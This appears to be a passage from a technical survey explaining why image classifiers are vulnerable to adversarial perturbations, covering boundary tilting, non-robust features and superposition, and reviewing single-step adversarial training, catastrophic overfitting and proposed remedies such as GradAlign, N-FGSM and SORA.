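They measure how far a linear classifier's boundary leans by comparing it with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. The nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector points along the line between the two averages. A linear classifier's deviation angle is the angle between its weight vector and that line. As the angle grows, the average distance to the boundary shrinks with the angle's cosine.

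For a two-dimensional example, let the data have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.001 along the second, both centred on zero and normally distributed. The true class is the sign of the first coordinate. A classifier with weights (cos θ, sin θ) has a deviation angle of θ, and Tanay and Griffin's formula gives the share of points that it mislabels as

(1/π) arctan(0.001 tan θ)

| Deviation angle | Mislabelled points | Distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary |
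|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 1 |
| 81° | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 89° | 1.8% | 0.017 |
| 89.9° | 17% | 0.0017 |

The boundary can come very close to the data points with almost no loss of accuracy, until its distance from them is about as small as the variation along the second axis.

Tanay and Griffin measured how far overfitting can tilt a boundary by taking their images with a black or white right half and replacing 5% of them with pure noise. With regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the SVM did not fit most of the noise images, and its deviation angle was 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image by using chance patterns in the noise, and the angle rose to 87 degrees. The perturbations that fooled this second classifier were barely visible and looked like noise, much like the one that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon.

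On 3s and 7s from MNIST, the angle rose from 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees with weak regularisation, so the average distance to the boundary shrank to about an eighth. Test error was lowest at a regularisation level between these two.

Regularisation helped only when the SVM worked on raw pixels. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled each pixel to the same variance, a common preprocessing step, test error fell to 1.2% but the angle was 86 degrees. Rescaling magnifies directions in which the data barely vary. The classifier can then rely on those directions without large weights, so the penalty no longer discourages the tilt.

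Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilt in the decision boundary that improves accuracy on new images from tilt that only fits the training set, and they conjecture that deep networks are affected by the second kind. This is difficult to reconcile with transfer, because two networks trained on different images would fit different noise, so their boundaries should tilt in different directions.

### Features that are useful but brittle

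A useful tilt would transfer between models because it comes from patterns that every sample of the data contains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that image datasets contain many such patterns.

A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, where y is +1 or −1 for the two classes. It is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test, so it helps on normal images, but the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

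Part of their analysis concerns two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. If the inputs are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose the first input has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best weights are then 1 and 200. This classifier is 98.7% accurate, compared with 84% for the nearest-centroid classifier. But its boundary is only 0.025 from the data on average, while the nearest-centroid boundary is 1 away, and shifting the second input by 0.05 toward the other class reduces its accuracy to about 1%.

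The accurate classifier has a deviation angle of 89 degrees, so it is extremely tilted, even without any overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when all directions have the same variance. The best weights then point along the line between the class averages, and there is no tilt.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use features of this kind. They slightly altered each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

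The target class was picked at random in one version and fixed for each original class in the other, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups the photographs into a few broad classes. With random targets, an image's visible content is almost unrelated to its label, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations. The attack may also have made each image look slightly more like its target. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it can account for a small part of the accuracy.

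The fixed targets give stronger evidence, despite the lower accuracy. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label real dogs as cats and get almost every test image wrong. The network instead classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class, not just noise from the first network's training set.

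A companion experiment removed the brittle features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took another image at random and changed it until an adversarially trained network responded to both images the same way. A new network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way was fairly robust on normal test images. When they used an ordinary network instead of the robust one to alter the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data can therefore make a network fragile or robust even when the training method stays the same.

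Brittle features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on the same kind of data would learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

Not all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer, and found that a new network could learn nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful brittle features are enough to cause fragility. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether these features are useful in a broader sense, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels.

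### Features in superposition

A newer explanation is that adversarial perturbations exploit interference between features. A layer with m units can represent at most m features along perpendicular directions, but networks seem to store many more, which researchers call superposition. The directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. In a normal image few features are active, so the interference is small. An attacker can activate many at once, chosen so that the interference adds up.

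Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Every input counts as evidence for one of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the inputs into m units before it answers. When m was smaller than k, PGD fooled the network, and its perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. The network with m equal to k is another linear model that is not fragile, like Tanay and Griffin's classifier of black and white halves.

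The same task shows that attacks transfer when networks arrange their features similarly. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The figure rose to 33% when inputs came in correlated pairs, and to 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring and the networks learned almost the same arrangement. Models trained on one task thus learn similar weights only to the extent that the data constrains them.

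The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. But the two-unit network, where the predictions were better, was only 58.7% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network.

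Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that regularisation may create vulnerabilities, but weight decay made networks much harder to fool in the experiments on enlarged MNIST digits. The two findings are compatible because the correlation describes the pattern of an attack, not how large a perturbation is needed to fool the network.

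Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition. Their toy networks store up to 100 features in 20 units, and store more when each feature occurs more rarely. More superposition generally made the networks less robust, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the second effect. They had to estimate superposition from how well a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, could reconstruct each layer's activations. The reconstructions were better for robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition.

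They also counted active features in ResNet-18 under attack. In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, but FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many. If interference is the main way to fool a network, it seems to matter more for PGD's repeated steps than for FGSM's single step, which is the case the linear explanation concerns.

### Directions that a layer suppresses

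*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Each linear layer in such a model amplifies some directions and almost erases others. The singular value decomposition of the layer's weight matrix ranks these directions by how strongly the layer responds to them.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that attacks tend to push a model's internal representations towards directions that the next layer almost erases, even when the attack's objective doesn't include this. Later layers then lose information about the image. Of the three models they tested, the one with the largest share of such directions was damaged most, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The attacks were also designed to spoil a description rather than change a label.

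### Which explanations conflict

Few experiments test rival explanations side by side. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues tried to make networks less linear through weight decay. Under FGSM, the effect on accuracy was inconclusive, but confidence was clearly correlated with weight decay. The test is indirect, because weight decay shrinks a network's slopes without making it less linear.

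Most of the explanations address different questions, and several causes can act in the same network. The table compares each pair.

| Explanations | Relationship |
|---|---|
| Linearity and tilting | They conflict over whether linearity is enough. Otherwise they fit together: tilt brings the boundary close, and linearity lets one gradient step reach it. |
| Linearity and non-robust features | No conflict. The first explains how tiny changes add up, the second why training gives weight to faint patterns. |
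| Linearity and superposition | They conflict over whether linearity is enough, but in both, many small effects add up. |
| Linearity and suppressed directions | No conflict. One concerns changes that a network amplifies, the other information that it loses. |
| Tilting and non-robust features | The geometry is the same. They conflict over whether deep networks tilt because of noise in the training set or because of real patterns, and the relabelled images favour real patterns. |
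| Tilting and superposition | No conflict. Overfitting and lack of room can each put a boundary in the wrong place. |
| Tilting and suppressed directions | No conflict. A tilted classifier responds strongly where the data barely vary, while a suppressed direction is one to which a layer barely responds. |
| Non-robust features and superposition | They conflict over whether a feature is brittle in itself or because of how a network stores it. Gorton and Lewis argue that the relabelled images fit superposition too, if perturbations activate mixtures of useful features. |
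| Non-robust features and suppressed directions | No conflict. An attack can add misleading patterns and also block correct ones. |
| Superposition and suppressed directions | No conflict. One concerns unwanted activity within a layer, the other the loss of wanted activity between layers. |

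## Training on single-step examples, and why it can collapse

Because FGSM needs so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could use it during training. They trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed images:

training loss = ½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε sign(g), y)

The input gradient g is computed from the current weights, so the perturbations change as the network learns. Networks trained this way resist FGSM, but many are vulnerable to most other attacks. Some lose all their robustness to stronger attacks within a few dozen training steps.

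### What the training loss penalises

For logistic regression, the attack reduces the margin m by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Training on perturbed inputs alone therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

This looks like L1 weight decay, which also discourages a large ‖w‖₁, but weight decay adds its penalty to the loss:

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁

Adversarial training subtracts the penalty from the margin, inside the logarithm, so the penalty's effect depends on how well the model already classifies the image. The table compares the two for ε‖w‖₁ = 1 and λ = ε.

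| Margin | Loss without attack | Added by adversarial training | Added by weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.186 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1 |

Unlike weight decay, the adversarial penalty almost disappears once the margin is large. Goodfellow and colleagues add that a model may never reach such a margin, and that if it underfits the data, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

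The two penalties also treat the overall size of the weights differently. Doubling w and b doubles both the margin m and ε‖w‖₁, which lowers the adversarial loss if m exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that are small relative to the margin they produce, even if they are large in absolute terms.

With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even further, because it penalises each class's weights as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for each class. In fact, the same perturbation applies to all of them. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training of maxout networks with ε = 0.25. When they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed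 it to train but did not improve its accuracy on new images.

For deep networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the penalty from the first-order approximation. The attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, so

½ loss(x) + ½ (loss(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = loss(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

The factor of one half is there because only half of the examples are perturbed. To first order, FGSM training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient. Training on L2 attacks gives a penalty on the L2 norm, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 as double backpropagation. Minimising such a penalty directly requires differentiating the gradient. FGSM training avoids this by treating the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights. As long as the signs of g stay the same, this gives the correct derivative of ε‖g‖₁.

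Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with either the explicit penalty or perturbed images, at many strengths. The two methods gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability, with vulnerability measured at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness levels. When perturbations can reach 8 levels, the first-order formula is less reliable, and a network can then lower the training loss without becoming robust.

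### The MNIST results of 2014

Adversarial training first reduced the test error of a maxout network on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, since the error on clean ones had levelled off. The larger network averaged 0.782% test error over five runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. This was the best published result for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from the previous best, 0.79%.

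FGSM with ε = 0.25 fooled the ordinary network on 89.4% of images. After adversarial training it fooled the network on 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size was no substitute, because noisy images are hardly more difficult than clean ones. A network trained with ±ε noise on each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%.

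The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM images made with the ordinary network's gradient, a slightly higher share than of those made with its own. This is odd in hindsight, because an attack should work better with the target network's gradient than with another network's. The gap is too small to prove anything, but later researchers found the same pattern with a larger difference.

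### Label leaking and gradient masking

These MNIST figures measure resistance only to the attack used in training. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that FGSM-trained networks were also not robust to PGD. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) attributes this weakness to the single step used in training, which is not enough to find the damaging points in the allowed region.

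Part of the problem is that a network can infer the correct label from an FGSM perturbation, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. The perturbation should be easy to detect because it covers every pixel, even if it is faint at each one. The remedy is to build the perturbation without using the correct label, for example by stepping towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

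Label leaking cannot be the whole explanation, because Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network also withstood single steps of this kind. The other cause is gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues identified. The FGSM training loss depends on only two points for each image, the original and the end of the step. A network can lower this loss by becoming robust, or by changing its gradient at the original image so that the step ends at a harmless point.

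Suppose a fairly robust network has a loss of 0.3 at the image, 0.5 halfway along the step and 0.7 at the end. Its training loss is the average of the first and last values, 0.5. A second network has losses of 0.1, 5 and 0.1 at the same points. Its training loss is only 0.1, though an attacker can easily fool it by stopping halfway.

Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained on single-step examples had small, sharp bends in the loss close to the training images. Single-step examples made on other networks therefore caused more errors than examples made on the network under attack. To prevent this, they trained on perturbations made with other, fixed networks. Changes in the loss of the network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations.

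### The collapse, step by step

Gradient masking can appear suddenly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter called this catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images, while the network still resists FGSM. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

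1. At the start, gradient alignment was about 0.85. The network was close to linear within the budget, so FGSM found nearly the worst perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment must be at least 0.5 in a very wide random network with one convolutional layer, and close to 1 for small budgets.
2. For about 22 epochs, FGSM training worked. Accuracy rose to 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.
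3. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped to 86.7%.
4. From then on, the FGSM images were no harder than clean ones. The network was in effect training on harmless images, and nothing in the training loss pushed it back towards robustness.

The near-linearity of random networks, which makes them easy to attack, is thus also the reason that FGSM training succeeds at first.

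The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, at ε = 10/255, so it doesn't require depth or many parameters. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. In its simplest form, the Laplace filter multiplies the centre pixel by 4 and subtracts the four adjacent ones. The result is zero on an evenly coloured patch, but raising the centre pixel by ε and lowering the adjacent ones by ε changes it to 8ε.

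On clean images, most of the ReLUs that follow this filter were off. Random noise within the perturbation budget switched nearly half of them on, so the gradient passed through different units and pointed in a different direction. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

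Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show how the loss bends along the attack direction by varying the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. In the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist steps of particular lengths. The pattern closely resembles the invented example above, in which the loss is low at both ends of the step and high in between.

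### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong, Rice and Kolter found that a random starting point within the budget can prevent the collapse. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. All the networks used the same techniques for fast training, and the PGD test had 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
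| Plain FGSM, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of ε | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Single-step training with a random start took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training. On MNIST, Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that single-step training can produce real robustness by checking two small networks with an exact solver, whose results masked gradients cannot distort. After single-step training with random starts, 96.8% of test images were provably classified correctly under every perturbation up to ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

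Wong, Rice and Kolter thought that random starts help because they train the network on perturbations from the whole allowed region, including those that change some pixels by less than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every pixel to change by the full ε in PGD training. Accuracy under PGD was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the network does not need to be trained on perturbations from the interior of the region.

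Their own explanation is that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. For a step of size α followed by clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With α = 1.25ε, the formula gives 0.89ε, or about 7 levels when ε is 8. With α = 2ε, it gives exactly ε, because a step that long always moves each pixel to its limit. This matches the table, where a step of 2ε led to the same collapse as plain FGSM.

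If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work as well as a random start. It reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for a random start and 36.4% for the full step, all with early stopping. But a shorter step only raises the budget at which training collapses. Random starts raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed at large enough budgets.

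The collapse also depends on the data. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so this result may have been due to chance.

### Aligned gradients and larger noise

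GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ loss at x, ∇ loss at x + r), where r is random noise within the budget

The GradAlign penalty is zero if the gradient keeps its direction, even if its length changes. It therefore discourages curvature in the loss but not steepness, which FGSM training itself reduces. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. It requires a second backpropagation through the gradient, which made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

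Other researchers could not always reproduce this. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran GradAlign three times at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and it collapsed each time. Their training settings may explain the difference, but a remedy that depends on the settings is harder to rely on.

You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss. The cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the logits and its curvature is never more than ½, so a quadratic formula gives an upper limit on the loss under attack. If Δ is the change in the logits and h is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the logits, then

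loss(x + η) ≤ loss(x) + Δ·h + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

They train on the right-hand side, either throughout or mainly in the early epochs, and report better robustness and a smoother loss when they combine it with existing fast methods. The last term penalises any large change in the logits, even one that makes the correct class more likely, so it should help prevent a network from classifying FGSM images more accurately than clean ones.

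In 2022 de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which draws the random start from a range wider than ε and doesn't clip the result back into the allowed region. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that random starts work by shortening the perturbation. If the noise ranges up to 2ε and the step is ε, the root-mean-square change is about 1.5ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues suggest that randomness helps because it varies where the step ends, so the network can't become robust at just one point.

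N-FGSM takes no more compute than a random start. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the AutoAttack suite at ε = 8/255. N-FGSM reached 47.8% after 32 minutes of training, and GradAlign reached 48.0% after 94 minutes. Plain random starts averaged 43.1% and varied much more from run to run.

### Drifting weights

Pan (November 2026) examined the collapse in much finer detail in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In one epoch of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 to 100 batches, and found that most of the fall happened within 75 batches.

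Accuracy under PGD fell only after the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations had declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. About 16% of the images that had withstood PGD failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be the images on which the network had favored the correct class by the smallest margins.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, in which recent values count most. The robustness of the averaged weights hardly changed over the 100 batches in which the training weights collapsed.

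| Measure | Training weights before | Training weights after | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | not reported |
| Accuracy under PGD, 10 steps | 44% | 11% | 44% to 46% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75 to 0.83 |

Pan next moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% to 77% of its starting value. On this account, the network drifts into collapse rather than finding a better solution there. The drift barely affects the training loss, so training does little to correct it.

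The 7.5% may understate the change. Pan's training procedure uses label smoothing, with target probabilities of 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the other nine. If Pan's measurement includes the smoothing, the loss can't fall below 1.44, while guessing gives 2.30. A change of 7.5% would then be about a sixth of the distance between guessing and the minimum loss.

The proposed remedy is to replace the training weights with the averaged ones whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In healthy runs it never fell by more than 6.5 points, and in collapsing runs the first drop was at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

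The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where Pan discovered the drift, because the average eventually drifts too. It has to be combined with a training method that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and perturbed images. Without resets, that method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With resets, none of four runs collapsed, but Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. One further run lost its robustness on test images while its validation accuracy under PGD stayed high, so it would not have triggered a reset.

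### Perturbations as triggers

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever it detects the pattern. They argue that in FGSM training the perturbation becomes a weak trigger for the correct class. This extends the idea of label leaking, in which the network also learns to infer the correct class from the perturbation.

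To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled it. At ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, training with random starts normally ended with 0.0% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. With the penalty, accuracy was 34.0% under the same attack and 14.8% under AutoAttack.

Their other evidence partly conflicts with this explanation. Perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in a healthy network but overlapped almost completely in a collapsed one. If the perturbations had become strong class triggers, they should have been easier to tell apart by class after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation. The penalty might also help just by making perturbations more varied.

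Two treatments for backdoors partly worked against the collapse. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images restored collapsed networks enough for FGSM training to continue, but the collapse tended to return. The second treatment penalized outlier weights, those far larger than the average for their layer. Collapsed networks had a few of these, much like the single filter that grew in the four-filter network. The penalty kept all three runs stable at 16/255, while a plain L2 penalty on all the weights did not prevent the collapse. Final accuracy with the outlier penalty was 36.2% under ten steps of PGD, but this greatly overstates the robustness, since accuracy was only 22.7% under 50 steps and 15.7% under AutoAttack.

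### Step sizes that follow the curvature

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues presented in June 2026, shortens the step when the loss starts to curve. Each training step already runs backpropagation at the perturbed image to update the weights, and continuing it through the first layer to the input also gives the input gradient at that image, g′. The cosine between g and g′ can therefore serve as a warning signal that requires almost no extra computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

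The same two gradients suggest how far to step. Let p = sign(g). The loss initially rises along p with slope ‖g‖₁, and at the end of a step of size α its slope is p·g′. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at a distance of

α / (1 − v), where v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, v is 0.5 and the maximum is at twice the step's length. If the slope has reversed, v is −1 and the maximum is at half the step's length. SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant and averages v over recent batches, so the step size for each batch depends on earlier batches. It also caps the step at 2ε and gives each pixel a random fraction of it.

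The table shows results at ε = 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and on 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

N-FGSM is thus robust on CIFAR-10 but has almost no robustness on PathMNIST. On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always used the longest allowed step, but on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step size. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step size, accuracy on PathMNIST under ten steps of PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random fractions lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On these images, adjusting the step to the curvature mattered much more than varying it at random, although Teymourian and colleagues stress both.

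### Single-step and multi-step training compared

Fast methods are hard to compare across papers because researchers use different networks, training schedules and data. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty of them and trained each three times under the same conditions. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for some of these methods. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

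| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |

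LIET, a single-step method from 2025, tries to remove information about the label during training. It comes within half a point of the best PGD result on all three datasets, in well under half the time. Pan's method with resets later reached 50.5%, 27.2% and 20.5%, matching PGD on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeding it on the other two, in roughly half the time.

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The single-step methods use averaged weights, so the fair comparison is with the last row, where PGD uses them too. Averaging alone adds six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, more than the difference between N-FGSM and LIET.

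The benchmark also makes the collapse look less serious than it is. Pan and Yao test the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation images, so a run that later collapsed is scored on its robustness before the collapse. That is why plain FGSM scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10, although it can end training with no robustness. Selecting by PGD can also miss masked gradients. Across three runs, ELLE, a method that encourages local linearity, averaged 50.7% under ten steps of PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. At least one of the selected networks was therefore far less robust than its PGD result suggested.

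## Models that resist the attack but are hard to train

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the linear explanation that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Engineers had designed ReLU, maxout and long short-term memory (LSTM) units to behave in very linear ways because that makes optimisation easier. An LSTM, for example, processes a sequence by adding new information to a running memory. If linear behaviour also lets tiny changes to the input add up, then the designs that made models easier to train also made them fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues called this a fundamental tension.

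### Saturation weakens both gradients

Engineers even keep sigmoid units away from saturation, because a saturated unit passes on little of either the training gradient or the input gradient. Each further layer compounds this. Let hˡ = Wˡxˡ⁻¹ + bˡ be the inputs to the units of layer l, and xˡ = φ(hˡ) their outputs, where x⁰ is the image. Backpropagation computes an error signal e for each layer from the one above it:

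eˡ = φ′(hˡ) × (Wˡ⁺¹)ᵀeˡ⁺¹, multiplied entry by entry

The gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i is eᵢˡxⱼˡ⁻¹, and the input gradient, which the attacker uses, is (W¹)ᵀe¹. The input gradient and the first layer's weight gradients therefore both depend on e¹, which includes a factor of φ′ from every hidden layer. For a sigmoid, φ′ is 0.25 when the unit's input is 0 and 0.0066 when it is 5. Over three layers, these factors multiply to 0.016 and 0.0000003, so a deeply saturated network barely learns in its early layers.

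Saturation moves the slope but doesn't remove it. If a network's output is close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for another, it must rise somewhere in between. Multiplying a sigmoid unit's weights and bias by ten makes it almost flat over most of its range and ten times steeper at the midpoint. An attack with perturbations limited to size ε fails only if it can't reach the steep part, and we can't determine this from the gradient at the image.

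### Units that respond only near a stored point

The units of a radial basis function (RBF) network respond only near a stored point μ. In its simplest form, a unit's output is

p = exp(−β‖x − μ‖₂²)

where β > 0 sets how quickly the output falls with distance. Far from any training image, a linear unit can still respond strongly, while an RBF unit reports that its class is absent.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with ε = 0.25. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. It also never assigned any class a probability above one half on the random-noise images that had almost always fooled the maxout network, while softmax regression assigned a class a probability that high on 59.8% of them.

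The RBF network's 1.2% confidence is not directly comparable with that of a softmax classifier. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so with ten classes the largest is never below 10%, whereas the outputs of an RBF network can all be close to zero.

RBF units make the link between trainability and robustness unusually explicit. For a single unit, the gradient with respect to the stored point is exactly the negative of the input gradient:

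∂p/∂μ = 2β(x − μ)p = −∂p/∂x

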